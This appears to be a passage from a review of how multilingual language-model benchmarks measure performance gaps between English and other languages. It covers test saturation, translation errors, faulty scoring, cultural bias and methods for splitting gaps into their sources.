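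XLGoBench explains why a score near 100% is a poor measure of the gap. In a hypothetical example, a model gets 0.1% of reasoning steps wrong in English and 0.3% in Telugu, and a single wrong step makes the answer wrong. Its accuracy is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the error rate per step and n is the number of steps, so the gap can be small on short problems and much larger on longer ones.

| Steps | English (%) | Telugu (%) | Gap (points) |
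| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 99.0 | 97.0 | 2.0 |
| 300 | 74.1 | 40.6 | 33.5 |
| 5,000 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

The model is three times as error-prone in Telugu as in English throughout, but on the ten-step test it still gets 98% of its English score. This effect, called saturation, occurs when a test is too easy for a model to show much difference between languages. Fable 5.2's 98.5% in Yoruba on Global-MMLU is therefore compatible with either a negligible or a large gap on hard work.

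Errors in the test itself also matter more when scores are high, because they account for a larger share of the few remaining wrong answers. Jain and colleagues cite a 1.2-point gap between English and Telugu for Gemini 2.5 Flash on translated school mathematics problems, which could reflect a real difference in ability or just a few faulty items. They expect the harder fixed tests of 2025 to saturate as well, including MMLU-ProX and BenchMAX, a multilingual suite with difficult coding tasks. Puzzles with adjustable difficulty avoid this, but long ones are expensive to run. They estimate that testing GLM-5.1 cost about $6,900.

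### Languages that beat English

Language models do not always perform best in English. In *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) gave three models 40 short yes-or-no questions in 12 languages. A typical question states that John deceived Mary and that Lucy was deceived by Mary, then asks whether Mary deceived Lucy. Native speakers answered 94% to 98% of the questions correctly in every language.

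| Language | GPT-4o (%) | Grok-3 (%) | DeepSeek-V3 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | 94 | 92 | 91 |
| Italian | 89 | 91 | 93 |
| Catalan | 92 | 87 | 77 |
| English | 82 | 91 | 75 |
| Greek | 72 | 66 | 63 |
| Japanese | 59 | 59 | 51 |

English was GPT-4o's sixth-best language and DeepSeek-V3's eighth-best. GPT-4o scored ten points higher in Catalan than in English, although Catalan has far less text. All three models were more accurate in languages whose vocabulary is closer to Spanish, while closeness to English had little relation to accuracy or was associated with lower accuracy. Moskvina and colleagues also cite a study of 26 languages in which models were better at finding information in long documents in Romance languages, Polish and Russian than in English.

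These results show that models do not always perform best in the language with the most training text. It is less clear how far the results generalize, because the 40 items all follow the same sentence pattern, the models had to reply in one word, and newer models have since replaced all three. A model that could write out its reasoning might well get nearly all of the items right in both English and Spanish.

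On broader tests, models usually score higher in English, but the gap with other languages that have plenty of text is small and sometimes absent. On MMLU-ProX, DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.8 points higher in French and Indonesian than in English. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), however, found that on questions without cultural content, every model did better in English than in each of 13 other languages. The gaps averaged 0.79 on a scale of estimated ability, but were only 0.37 for French and 0.44 for Chinese. On tasks tied to a local culture, models can do better in another language than in English, and in *CulturALL* (2026) translating the prompts into English lowered accuracy.

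## How much of the measured gap comes from the tests

Faults in a test can account for most of a measured gap. Correcting the questions and scoring in a translated set of school mathematics problems cut the average gap of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 5.4 points to 0.4. On XNLI, retranslating the items cut XLM-R's transfer gap by about two fifths. Other faults make a gap look smaller than it is.

### Translation errors in XNLI

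A mistranslation can leave an XNLI item with the wrong label. *Translation Errors Significantly Impact Low-Resource Languages in Cross-Lingual Learning* (Agrawal, Fazili and Jyothi, 2024) gives an example from Urdu. The English premise describes a day as "pretty scary", which contradicts the hypothesis that it was relaxing, but the Urdu premise describes the day as beautiful. XLM-R's answer of "neutral" was sensible for the Urdu sentences but was marked wrong.

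To estimate how often this happens, Agrawal and colleagues asked native speakers to label 200 items per language in English, Hindi and Urdu. *Myanmar XNLI* (2025), a Burmese version of the test, includes a similar check. The table shows how often the new labels matched the official ones, with the original XNLI check for comparison.

| Study | English (%) | Translation (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conneau and colleagues | 85 | French 83 |
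| *Myanmar XNLI* | 71.25 | Burmese 63.25 |
| Agrawal and colleagues | 90.5 | Hindi 66.5, Urdu 60 |

People disagree about inference even in English, where agreement ranges from 71% to 91% across studies, so the useful figure is each study's drop in agreement from English. The drop is 2 points for French, 8 for Burmese, 24 for Hindi and about 30 for Urdu, so the French result was a poor guide to the other languages.

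Agrawal and colleagues then retranslated the English test items with Google Translate and tested the same XLM-R model, fine-tuned on English, on both the old and new translations. With the new translations, its accuracy rose from 74.0% to 81.8% in Urdu and from 72.7% to 77.3% in Swahili, but only from 84.8% to 85.9% in Spanish. The model scored 89.3% in English, so the average gap over the 14 languages fell from 9.4 points to 5.7, and the gap in Urdu halved.

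Machine translation is usually more literal than human translation, so some of this improvement may come from items staying closer to the English ones the model learned from, rather than from removing errors. But native speakers also chose the official label more often when reading Google's versions, 80% of the time in Hindi and 71% in Urdu, so many of the errors in the human translations were real.

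Agrawal and colleagues also report a larger effect, a gap that shrinks from 7 points to 2.7. That comparison used items translated into each language and then back into English. Because the model was reading English throughout, the 2.7-point gap is weak evidence of how well it handles Urdu or Swahili.

*XNLI 2.0* (2023) replaced all of the human test translations with Google's. This removes many mistakes, but it makes every score depend on the quality of one translation system, which is probably weakest in the languages with the least text.

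### Faulty questions and faulty scoring in MGSM

MGSM is a set of 250 English school mathematics problems that professionals translated into ten languages. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on it in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English, 95.2% in Swahili and 80.0% in French. GPT-5 seemed unlikely to have more trouble with French than with Swahili, so the researchers examined the questions and the scoring program.

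The translated questions and the scoring program both had faults. One German question asked how many girls were in the scouts, where the English asked how many were not. Another said "5 times less" instead of "5 less". The scoring program was designed for English number formats. In French, a model may write two thousand as "2.000", which was read as a decimal equal to 2. The program also rejected answers in Bengali numerals, which Google's Gemma 3 27B often used. Fixing the scoring alone raised that model's Bengali score from 45.2% to 86.4%.

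To correct the questions, Peter and colleagues picked out translated questions that most of the strong models had answered wrongly and had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate them again. They also reworded 22 of the English questions, most of which were ambiguous. They published scores for each correction separately, and the table shows the resulting gap in points, averaged over the ten languages.

| Model | Original test | New scoring only | New questions only | Both |
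| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 14.0 | 9.5 | 10.1 | 5.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.6 | 9.3 | 8.9 | 6.8 |

The two strongest models had almost no real gap on these problems, while the Gemma models kept a third to two thirds of theirs. But the correction method may understate the gap. If the models still failed a new translation, Peter and colleagues translated it again or reworded the question, which could have made some questions easier. The strongest models also score near the maximum on the corrected test, so they may still have a gap on harder mathematics.

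Fixed questions can also hide part of a gap. *MGSM-Pro* (2026) changes the names, numbers and context in MGSM problems. Qwen3 32B scored 10.9 points lower in Swahili than in English on the original problems, and 21.4 points lower on the most heavily changed version. Models may have memorized some of the published problems, or the new versions may be harder. But Gemma 2 9B's gap narrowed slightly, from 6.1 points to 4.7, as its scores fell by more than 25 points in both languages.

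### The language of the instructions

Scores can also depend on the language of the instructions around each question, which changed XGLM's Chinese score on XNLI by 15 points. *MuBench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a suite of translated tests in 61 languages, provides both native and English instructions and reports that English ones often give better results. Another experiment in the paper randomly replaced parts of each prompt, such as the instructions or an answer option, with text in other languages. Small models often scored higher on these mixed prompts than they averaged on single-language prompts, apparently because some of the text was now in English. Larger models tended to score lower.

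Whether a test gives its instructions in English or in the language being tested can affect the measured gap. With native-language instructions, a model may score low because it misunderstood the instructions, even though it could have answered the question. English instructions reduce that risk, but they are not what a Thai or Tamil speaker would normally type.

### Traces of translation

Even an accurate translation can make a test item harder. English inference models tend to answer "entailment" when the premise and hypothesis share many words. XNLI's translators worked on the two sentences separately, so they could translate the same English word differently in each. If both English sentences contain "house", for example, one Spanish sentence might have "casa" and the other "vivienda". The label is still correct, but the two sentences share fewer words, so the model loses a clue it relied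 on in English.

Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020), in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, tested for this effect by changing the training data. They machine-translated the English training pairs into Finnish and back, which produced English pairs with similar inconsistencies, and fine-tuned XLM-R on them. The fine-tuning data was still all in English, yet the model's average gap on the XNLI development set fell from 10.0 points to 6.8. Most of the change came from higher scores in the other languages, and the rest from a slightly lower score in English.

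The paraphrased data did not make XLM-R better at inference in general. Its accuracy rose from 67.3% to 76.7% on an English stress test with misleading word overlap, as one would expect if the model now relied less on shared words, but fell from 78.4% to 60.6% on a test of antonyms.

Artetxe and colleagues also had native speakers write 2,490 new pairs in Spanish and professionals translate them into English. Training on the paraphrased data made almost no difference on the Spanish originals (81.0% before, 80.8% after) but helped a little on the English translations (77.5% before, 78.8% after), so the benefit was specific to translated text. With the ordinary training data, XLM-R scored 3.5 points lower on the English translations than on the Spanish originals, although it was trained on the task in English.

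### Questions about American life

A correctly translated question may still be about the United States. MMLU, the English test on which Global-MMLU is based, includes questions on American history, law and voting behavior. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2025) had 200 annotators review 2,850 MMLU questions, 50 from each subject. The annotators marked whether a correct answer required knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect of English. At least three people reviewed each question, and a mark was applied if at least half of them agreed.

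By this measure, 28% of the questions were culturally sensitive, including 68% of those in the humanities and about 3% of those in science and mathematics. Of the culture labels, 86.5% were for Western culture, and 84.9% of the region labels were for North America or Europe.

Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models in each language on the whole sample, on the culturally sensitive questions and on the rest. Compared with the whole-sample ranking, an average of 5.7 models changed places on the sensitive questions and 3.4 on the rest. Some of that difference arises because the non-sensitive questions make up 72% of the whole sample and so largely determine its ranking. The subjects also differ, with more than half of the sensitive questions coming from the humanities and 45% of the others from science and mathematics. A model that is good at mathematics would therefore rank lower on the sensitive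 set, regardless of what it knew about America.

The effect on differences between languages seems smaller. For languages with little digital text, the standard deviation of the scores averaged 6.78 points on the sensitive questions and 6.37 on the others. For languages with plenty, the averages were 3.86 and 3.21. Leaving out the American questions would therefore remove only a little of the variation.

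*MuBench* supports this, although its filter was much less strict. Han and colleagues used GPT-4o to flag questions whose meaning or answer might change in another culture, and removed them from all 61 languages. The filter flagged only about 2% of the MMLU items. On the remaining questions, GPT-4o's average score was 2.3 points below its English score on MMLU, 10.8 points below on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, and 11.2 points below on an inference test. GPT-4o also translated the questions, and translation may still account for some of these gaps. Human raters gave the translations high marks in most of the 17 languages they checked, but lower marks in Chinese and Japanese.

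### Choosing a model on English data

The choice among saved versions of a fine-tuned model is an extra source of error in transfer gaps. Researchers commonly picked the version that scored best on English development data.

Choosing models by their English development scores can leave large differences in their scores in other languages. In *Don't Use English Dev*, Keung, Lu and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned mBERT ten times on the same English news stories, changing only the random seed, and used English development data to pick a version from each run. The ten models scored between 96.8% and 97.7% on the English development data, but between 63.4% and 78.4% on French stories. The spread was smaller on XNLI, at most 4.3 points (in Thai), but in half of the languages it was over 2.5 points, enough for a new method to look like a significant improvement by luck.

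Choosing between saved versions of a model by their English accuracy was sometimes worse than choosing at random. Keung and colleagues compared pairs of saved versions of mBERT and counted how often the one with the better English score was also better in the target language. On XNLI, this was true for 88% of the pairs in French, 44% in Swahili and 35% in Turkish. Their explanation is that mBERT gradually forgets some of what it learned about other languages while it trains on English examples.

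One recommendation is to also report an oracle score, which is the score of the version that does best on development data in the target language. It shows roughly the best result that fine-tuning on English could achieve. Testers who only prompt a finished chat model don't have to choose between versions.

### INCLUDE-2.0: exam questions translated into English

Most of the tests so far were written in English and translated into the other languages. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, reversed this. With the help of native speakers, they collected over 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages from school, university, professional and licensing exams in 86 countries. GPT-5.5 then translated every question into English. The comparison is between each model's answers to the two versions of the same question.

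GPT-5.5 also sorted the questions into four types. Region-agnostic questions, such as physics problems, have the same answer everywhere. Region-conditional questions, such as those about speed limits, have answers that depend on the country. Region-anchored questions are about well-documented facts, such as a country's capital. Region-embedded questions are about things recorded mainly in local sources, such as a traditional instrument. In a sample of 100 questions, its labels matched those of human annotators about 80% of the time.

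The table shows accuracy on all questions and the language gap for each type. A negative gap means the model did better in the original language than in English.

| Model | Original (%) | English (%) | Gap, agnostic | Gap, conditional | Gap, anchored | Gap, embedded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.7 | 71.2 | −5.6 | −8.0 | −4.7 | −11.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.5 | 71.3 | −2.7 | −4.6 | −3.6 | −9.1 |
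| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.5 | 70.2 | −1.0 | −8.2 | −1.1 | −6.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.3 | 64.7 | 1.2 | −1.3 | −2.1 | −6.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 58.6 | 62.0 | 7.3 | 3.6 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7 | 47.8 | 17.2 | 9.5 | 17.8 | 5.9 |

All four commercial models did better in the original languages, but only one of the 19 open-weight models in the main results did, Gemma 4 31B. The commercial models' advantage appeared across many languages. Leaving out the region-agnostic questions, Romanou and colleagues found a significant difference in 210 combinations of commercial model and language, and 208 of them favored the original language.

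One explanation is that the models recall local facts more easily in the local language. This fits well with the finding that the commercial models gained most from the original wording on region-embedded questions. But those questions are also the hardest to translate, since English may have no word for a local dish or custom.

Gemini 3.5 Flash also scored 5.6 points higher in the original language on region-agnostic questions, such as those on physics, where local knowledge cannot explain the difference. Either the translations lost something or the originals had an advantage. Loss in translation is plausible because people did not check all of GPT-5.5's translations, and the benchmark's largest subject, with 28,000 questions, is language and linguistics. A question about which word is spelled correctly may make no sense in English. Even professional translation into English lowered XLM-R's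 accuracy on the Spanish inference test.

The models may also have seen some of the original exams during training. About 22% of the questions come from existing public benchmarks, mostly in languages with plenty of text, and past exam papers are often online. A model that had memorized a question in Korean would probably benefit less from that when answering a new English translation. Separate results for the public and newly collected questions would help test this.

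Romanou and colleagues list translation quality, training data, tokenization and sensitivity to the prompt as possible causes, but their data cannot show which of these are responsible. The results are so far only weak evidence that Gemini or GPT-5.5 understands other languages better than English.

The results for weak models are easier to interpret. Poor translations would lower Mistral 7B's English scores and memorized exams would raise its scores on the originals, so both faults would make its measured gap of 12.1 points too small. The gap also looks smaller because the model's scores are low. After correction for guessing, its score on the original exams is only 47% of its English score.

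Most of this gap seems to come from the models' general difficulty with the languages. Of the region-specific questions that Mistral 7B answered correctly in English, it got 52.3% wrong in the original language, compared with 52.0% for region-agnostic questions. Among the open-weight models, these two rates never differed by more than 5.8 percentage points.

On 13.6% of the region-anchored and region-embedded questions, the models as a group did no better than chance in either language. The share was 34% for Ghana and 30% for Nigeria. Romanou and colleagues interpret these questions as testing facts the models lack. But on about half of the Ghanaian and Nigerian questions in this group, the models did significantly worse than chance, which could also mean the answer keys contain mistakes.

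Because each language has its own exams, INCLUDE-2.0 cannot show which languages the models handle best.

### What a fair measurement requires

Translating a test puts the target language at a disadvantage, whether that is English or another language. Using tests translated in both directions makes it possible to estimate T, the points a model loses when it reads a translation. If G is the model's real advantage in English, the measured gap is G + T on tests written in English and G − T on tests written in the other language.

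For XLM-R in English and Spanish, Artetxe and colleagues published all four scores:

G + T = 90.5 − 85.5 = 5.0

G − T = 77.5 − 81.0 = −3.5

Solving these equations gives a real gap of about 0.8 points and a loss of about 4.3 points from translation. The estimate is rough because it assumes that translation lowers scores by the same amount in both directions and that the real gap is the same on both sets of questions. Even so, translation could account for most of the 5-point gap between English and Spanish on XNLI. The result should not be extended to Urdu or Swahili, where XLM-R's gap is about three times as large and the translations may have other faults.

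Few benchmarks have the data needed to measure how much of the gap comes from the tests. *XNLIeu* (2024) comes close for Basque. It has a machine translation of XNLI, a hand-corrected version of that translation, and a separate native test written in Basque. The premises of the native test come from news published after the models' pretraining data was released, so the models cannot have memorized them. The benchmark lacks only an English translation of the native test.

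Native speakers should check the labels in both languages, since a 60% match in Urdu is hard to interpret without the 90.5% match in English. If a question is faulty in one language, the testers should drop it from all of them, as Han and colleagues did, so that every language has the same questions. Singh and colleagues recommend reporting culturally sensitive questions separately, which preserves information that filtering would discard.

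Someone also has to read the models' replies. Romanou and colleagues at first accepted an answer only if it appeared as a single letter inside a particular tag. After reading the replies, they began accepting other clear answers, such as a letter without the tag.

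## Splitting the gap into its sources

A language gap could have several causes even if the test were faultless. A model may represent Swahili poorly, or represent it well but fail to apply a task it learned in English. It may also misread a question and then reason correctly about the wrong problem. Researchers separate these causes in fine-tuned encoders by varying the language of the training and test data. With generative models, they either analyze thousands of scores statistically or give the model a correct intermediate step and measure how much its accuracy recovers.

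### Five terms for fine-tuned encoders

In 2023, Artetxe and colleagues proposed a way to split the transfer gap that needs labelled data only in English. They machine-translate an English training set and test set into the target language and then back into English, which gives three versions of each set: original English (en), the target language (tgt) and back-translated English (bt). Below, acc(T, E) is the accuracy of a multilingual model fine-tuned on version T and tested on version E, and acc_mono is the same measure for a comparable English-only model.

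Suppose the experiments gave these accuracies, which are invented:

| Model | Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English-only | Original English | Original English | 91 |
| Multilingual | Original English | Original English | 88 |
| Multilingual | Back-translated English | Back-translated English | 84 |
| Multilingual | Original English | Back-translated English | 82 |
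| Multilingual | Target language | Target language | 80 |
| Multilingual | Original English | Target language | 77 |

The five sources of loss are then:

| Source of loss | Formula | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information lost in translation | [acc(en, en) − acc(bt, bt)] / 2 | (88 − 84) / 2 = 2 |
| Distribution shift from translation | [acc(bt, bt) − acc(en, bt)] / 2 | (84 − 82) / 2 = 1 |
| Source representation quality | acc_mono(en, en) − acc(en, en) | 91 − 88 = 3 |
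| Target representation quality | acc(en, en) − acc(tgt, tgt) − information lost | 88 − 80 − 2 = 6 |
| Misalignment | acc(tgt, tgt) − acc(en, tgt) − distribution shift | 80 − 77 − 1 = 2 |

Information lost covers mistranslations and any clues that translation removes. When the training and test sets have both been machine-translated, they match, so any drop in accuracy must come from lost information. Distribution shift is the accuracy lost by training on human-written text and testing on machine-translated text, even when the meaning is intact. Back-translated text has been translated twice, so both formulas divide by two to get the loss from one translation.

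Source representation quality is the drop in English performance when a multilingual model is used instead of an English-only model. Target representation quality is the further drop when the multilingual model is trained and tested on the task in the target language. Misalignment is the additional drop when the model is trained on the task in one language and tested in another.

The five terms add up to 14 points, which is 91 minus 77. They always add up to the full gap, because the accuracies in between cancel out.

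Which terms matter depends on how a developer handles the target language:

| Method | Terms that apply | Loss in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot transfer | Source quality, target quality, misalignment | 3 + 6 + 2 = 11 |
| Translate-train | Source quality, target quality, distribution shift | 3 + 6 + 1 = 10 |
| Translate-test | Information lost, distribution shift | 2 + 1 = 3 |

Zero-shot transfer involves no machine translation, so its expected accuracy on text that people wrote in the target language is 91 − 11 = 80%. The transfer gap is smaller than 11 points because it is measured from the multilingual model's own English score of 88%. The 3 points lost to source representation quality lower both scores equally, so they do not contribute to the gap. The remaining gap is 8 points, with 6 from target representation quality and 2 from misalignment.

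### What the estimates showed

Artetxe and colleagues applied the formulas to six classification tasks and 15 target languages, using XLM-R as the multilingual model and RoBERTa as the English-only model. Five of the languages were European and related to English. Of the ten unrelated languages, five, including Turkish and Japanese, had plenty of text available, and five, including Oromo and Uyghur, had little.

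In most tasks, misalignment lowered performance much less than poor representation quality did. XLM-R could usually apply what it had learned from English examples to another language, but it was worse at the task in that language to begin with. The loss from poor target representations was far larger in unrelated languages than in related ones, and largest in those with little text. Artetxe and colleagues concluded that transfer works well during fine-tuning, but they questioned how much pretraining on English text improves a model's other languages.

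Poor representations hardly mattered for Amazon reviews, but they did for story endings and science questions. Tasks that depended heavily on the quality of the English representations also tended to depend on the quality of the target-language ones. These differences between tasks help explain why translating the test into English, which avoids the multilingual model, beat zero-shot transfer on story endings but not on reviews.

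Translation caused the largest loss on the science questions, which contain technical terms and short answer options that are hard to translate without context. It caused little loss on the stories, which consist of five short, simple sentences. Most of the loss came from information lost in translation, but distribution shift also had a noticeable effect, especially on XNLI.

### Assumptions behind the five terms

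Dividing the round-trip loss by two assumes that translating into a language loses as much information as translating out of it. In the invented example, the round trip lost 4 points of information. If all of that was lost translating into the target language, target representation quality would account for 4 points instead of 6, and if it was all lost translating back, 8 points. By the same reasoning, misalignment could account for anywhere from 1 to 3 points. Representation quality would still account for more than misalignment, but the exact split is uncertain, particularly for languages like Oromo, where the two directions of translation may differ a lot in quality.

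Artetxe and colleagues also use "representation quality" broadly. They count one model's representations as better than another's if fine-tuning the model gives higher accuracy, without inspecting the vectors inside XLM-R. The term therefore includes anything that makes a model worse in a language, from poor tokenization to facts it never learned.

The method leaves out differences between the languages' own test sets, which may be the largest source of loss on MARC. Artetxe and colleagues also fine-tuned each model only once, so small differences between terms are unreliable, and they tested only encoders on classification. Nobody fine-tunes a chat model separately on each version of a test, so generative models need other methods.

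### Multilingual GSM-Symbolic

A statistical alternative is to test many models in many languages and estimate how much each property of the model and the language matters. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, October 2026) did this with 30,000 school mathematics problems in 15 languages. A program generated 20 problems per language from each of 100 templates by changing the names and numbers.

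Native speakers translated the templates with help from language models and adapted currencies, units and cultural references. The problems have the same reasoning steps and arithmetic across languages, but they aren't word-for-word translations. Converting the English problems to metric units changed average accuracy by less than a point, so the different units probably don't explain the gap.

The researchers tested 35 open-weight models from nine families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They ran 11 of the models twice, with and without long written reasoning before the answer, giving 46 sets of results. All prompts were zero-shot, with instructions in the language of the problem.

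They then fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression in which some influences get a coefficient and others get a separate offset for each group. For each answer, π is the probability that it is correct:

log[π / (1 − π)] = β₀ + β₁·size + β₂·resources + β₃·reasoning + β₄·distance + other terms + u

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. The "other terms" are fertility (how many tokens the tokenizer splits a word into) and interactions, which let one property change the effect of another. The offsets, written together as u, cover the model family, the model, whether reasoning was on, the language, the template and each model-language pair. Without them, seven sizes of Qwen2.5 would count as independent pieces of evidence, although they share much of their training.

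Resource level is the logarithm of a language's page count in Common Crawl, a large public web crawl. Distance is how much a language's grammar differs from English grammar, based on 103 features such as word order and case marking.

| Property | Coefficient | What the coefficient compares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model size | 1.77 | 3.6 times as many parameters |
| Resource level | 0.77 | 7.3 times as many web pages |
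| Reasoning | 0.67 | Reasoning on instead of off |
| Distance from English | −0.25 | One standard deviation more distance |
| Resource level × size | −0.27 | Change in the resource effect with 3.6 times as many parameters |
| Resource level × reasoning | −0.20 | Change in the resource effect with reasoning on |

A coefficient of 0.77 would raise a model's score from 50% to 68%, or from 90% to 95%. The coefficients for size, resources and distance are per standard deviation, so their ranking depends partly on which models and languages the researchers chose. If they had tested only models between 7 and 32 billion parameters, size would have looked less important.

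Size has the largest coefficient, but larger models are better in every language, so that coefficient alone explains little about the gap. The interactions are more useful. Based on them, the resource coefficient is about 1.17 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 0.46 for one with 32 billion, both with reasoning off, so large models depend less on how much text a language has. Saturation in English could explain some of this. When Enevoldsen and colleagues kept only models that scored below 90% in English, the interaction between size and resources shrank from −0.27 to −0.19 but remained significant.

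Neither larger models nor reasoning clearly reduced the penalty for grammatical distance. That penalty is hard to interpret because distant languages also tended to have high fertility. Similarly, Da Silva and Eicher point out that resource level correlates with language family, writing system and tokenization, so its coefficient shouldn't be read as the effect of adding text alone.

The same coefficients can express the effect of a shortage of text as a difference in model size. By this calculation, a 32-billion-parameter model performs in Marathi like a 10-billion-parameter model in English. This threefold difference is an average from the fitted model, and it seems to understate the gap for Marathi in the Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters scored 86.7% in Marathi, about the same as the 4-billion version in English (87.1%). Qwen2.5 with 72 billion scored 80.2%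 in Marathi, slightly less than the 3-billion version in English (81.5%).

Two of the paper's estimates vary between sections. The size coefficient is 1.77 in the abstract and the full table of estimates but 1.88 in the results discussion. The interaction between resources and size is −0.27 in the abstract but −0.25 in the conclusion. The 1.88 and −0.25 match a simpler fit in the appendix that leaves out reasoning, so they are probably left over from another version of the analysis. The differences are too small to affect the findings.

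### Predicting a language, and the Apertus anomaly

Resource level, distance and fertility together explain 92% of the variation in average difficulty between languages, but only 23% of the variation in how particular models do in particular languages. Enevoldsen and colleagues left out one language at a time and predicted its scores from the others. On average, their predictions were off by 3.2 points for a language's overall difficulty and by 6.0 points for a given model in that language. Adding results from ten templates in the missing language cut the error for a given model to 4.2 points, but adding only one or two increased it.

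The largest misses include Apertus, an open model whose developers published its training data. From its size, the 70-billion-parameter version should have scored about 75% in English, but it scored 23%, while averaging 58.5% in the other 14 languages. It is one of three groups of models in the study with public pretraining data, and their average gaps at first seem to follow the share of English in that data:

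| Family | English share of pretraining data | Average gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apertus | 40% | −20.7 |
| EuroLLM | 50% | 7.0 |
| Olmo 3 | 90% | 25.0 |
| Olmo 2 | 90% | 41.7 |

The pattern is weaker than it looks. A model that solves most of these problems in other languages is unlikely to do worse in English because its English is poor. Apertus's negative gap may instead come from how it formats its answers, since Enevoldsen and colleagues asked for the final number in a special box and marked any reply without a readable answer as wrong.

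EuroLLM's average gap includes a 1.7-billion-parameter version that scored 0.6% in English and 0.4% in other languages. The researchers excluded this version from the regression because its outputs repeatedly exceeded the length limit. Without it, the average gap is 10.4 points. The largest EuroLLM had a gap of only 12.9 points but scored just 2.1% in Marathi.

The two Olmo families have the same share of English but very different gaps, so later training must matter too. Within Olmo 3, the 7-billion-parameter version trained to reason at length had a gap of 23.5 points, compared with 42.8 for the ordinary version. Enevoldsen and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from these families, which differ in age and in their training after pretraining.

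### Is the problem understanding the question?

The regression relates accuracy to properties of models and languages, but does not show where an answer goes wrong. In *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) studied models that write out their reasoning, usually in English whatever the language of the question. Given a Swahili problem, such a model in effect translates it into English, solves it in English and replies in Swahili. It can fail at any of these stages, but the researchers traced most of the gap to the first.

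To test understanding, Kang and colleagues started the model's reasoning with a sentence that restates the question in the benchmark's own English wording. To test the writing of the reply, they took the answer from the reasoning instead of the final response. The table shows the effect of the English restatement on Qwen3-4B for the easiest and hardest of their three sets of mathematics problems.

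| Language | Easiest, unaided (%) | Easiest, restated (%) | Hardest, unaided (%) | Hardest, restated (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 96.5 | 95.2 | 53.9 | 54.9 |
| German | 88.0 | 89.6 | 51.2 | 51.2 |
| Bengali | 83.2 | 94.4 | 44.8 | 49.1 |
| Telugu | 69.9 | 87.7 | 40.8 | 50.1 |
| Swahili | 29.3 | 88.0 | 28.8 | 50.4 |

Kang and colleagues turned these results into shares of the gap. If S₀ is the unaided accuracy, S_U the accuracy with the restatement, S_T the accuracy when the answer comes from the reasoning, and S_UT the accuracy with both changes, the part due to understanding is:

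understanding = [(S_U − S₀) + (S_UT − S_T)] / 2

The formula averages the benefit of the restatement with and without the other change, so the order of the two changes doesn't matter. A similar formula gives the part of the gap due to writing the reply, and the rest counts as reasoning. On the easiest problems, Qwen3-4B's gap in Swahili is 67 points, of which about 59 come from understanding, 2 from writing the reply and 6 from reasoning.

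Understanding was also the main source of the gap overall in most of the other models and tests, including science questions from MMLU-ProX. The problem is smaller in larger models. On the easiest problems in Swahili, the restatement raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 7.2% to 67.7%, but Qwen3-14B's only from 73.3% to 92.0%. Across ten languages and five models, accuracy relative to the best language also correlated with the quality of the model's own translations into English (0.951).

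However, the restatement replaces a translated question with the original, so besides fixing misunderstandings, it may also correct mistranslations in the test. The easiest problems overlap with MGSM, where Peter and colleagues found many mistranslations. These errors are unlikely to explain the 59-point gain in Swahili, but they could account for part of the smaller gains in other languages.

The share assigned to reasoning is also uncertain. In German, understanding explains only about 2 points of the 8.5-point gap on the easiest problems, which leaves nearly 7 for reasoning. But the model had the English question and was reasoning in English, so it is unclear why it would reason worse. Scoring problems, or a conflict between the English restatement and a faulty German question, may explain some of the remaining gap.

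### Translating only when the model is lost

If a model fails mostly because it misreads questions, a system could translate only the ones it misreads. Kang and colleagues trained a small classifier to detect misread questions from the model's internal state at the end of its reasoning. When the classifier flagged a question, they had GPT-4.1 translate it into English, put the translation at the start of the reasoning and reran the model.

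On the easiest mathematics problems, this raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy from 81.1% to 88.0% while translating 19% of the questions. Translating all of them gave 89.4%. How much translation the method avoids depends on the language, since the classifier flagged 86% of the Swahili questions and less than 4% of the German ones. On the science questions, the method raised accuracy from 72.7% to 74.3%, less than half the gain from translating everything, which gave 76.5%. It also relies on a stronger outside model that understands the language, and such a model may not exist for the languages with the least text.

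### Evidence that losses build up

Enevoldsen and colleagues disagree that the gap comes mainly from failures to understand the question. Their templates include worked solutions, which let them check how far a model got. For example, if a baker makes 30 rolls, sells 12 and packs the rest in bags of 6, the solution is 30 − 12 = 18, then 18 / 6 = 3. The researchers counted how many of the numbers used in the calculations (30, 12, 18 and 6) and how many of the results (18 and 3) appeared anywhere in the response, then checked the final answer.

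They fitted a regression for each stage. Resource level mattered more at every step, and so did distance from English:

| Stage | Resource level | Distance from English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers going into the calculations | 0.32 | −0.08 |
| Results of the calculations | 0.45 | −0.15 |
| Final answer | 0.77 | −0.25 |

The appendix gives slightly different resource coefficients (0.30, 0.42 and 0.71), but they follow the same pattern. Enevoldsen and colleagues argue that if models failed only at reading the question, the effect would appear at the start and not keep growing.

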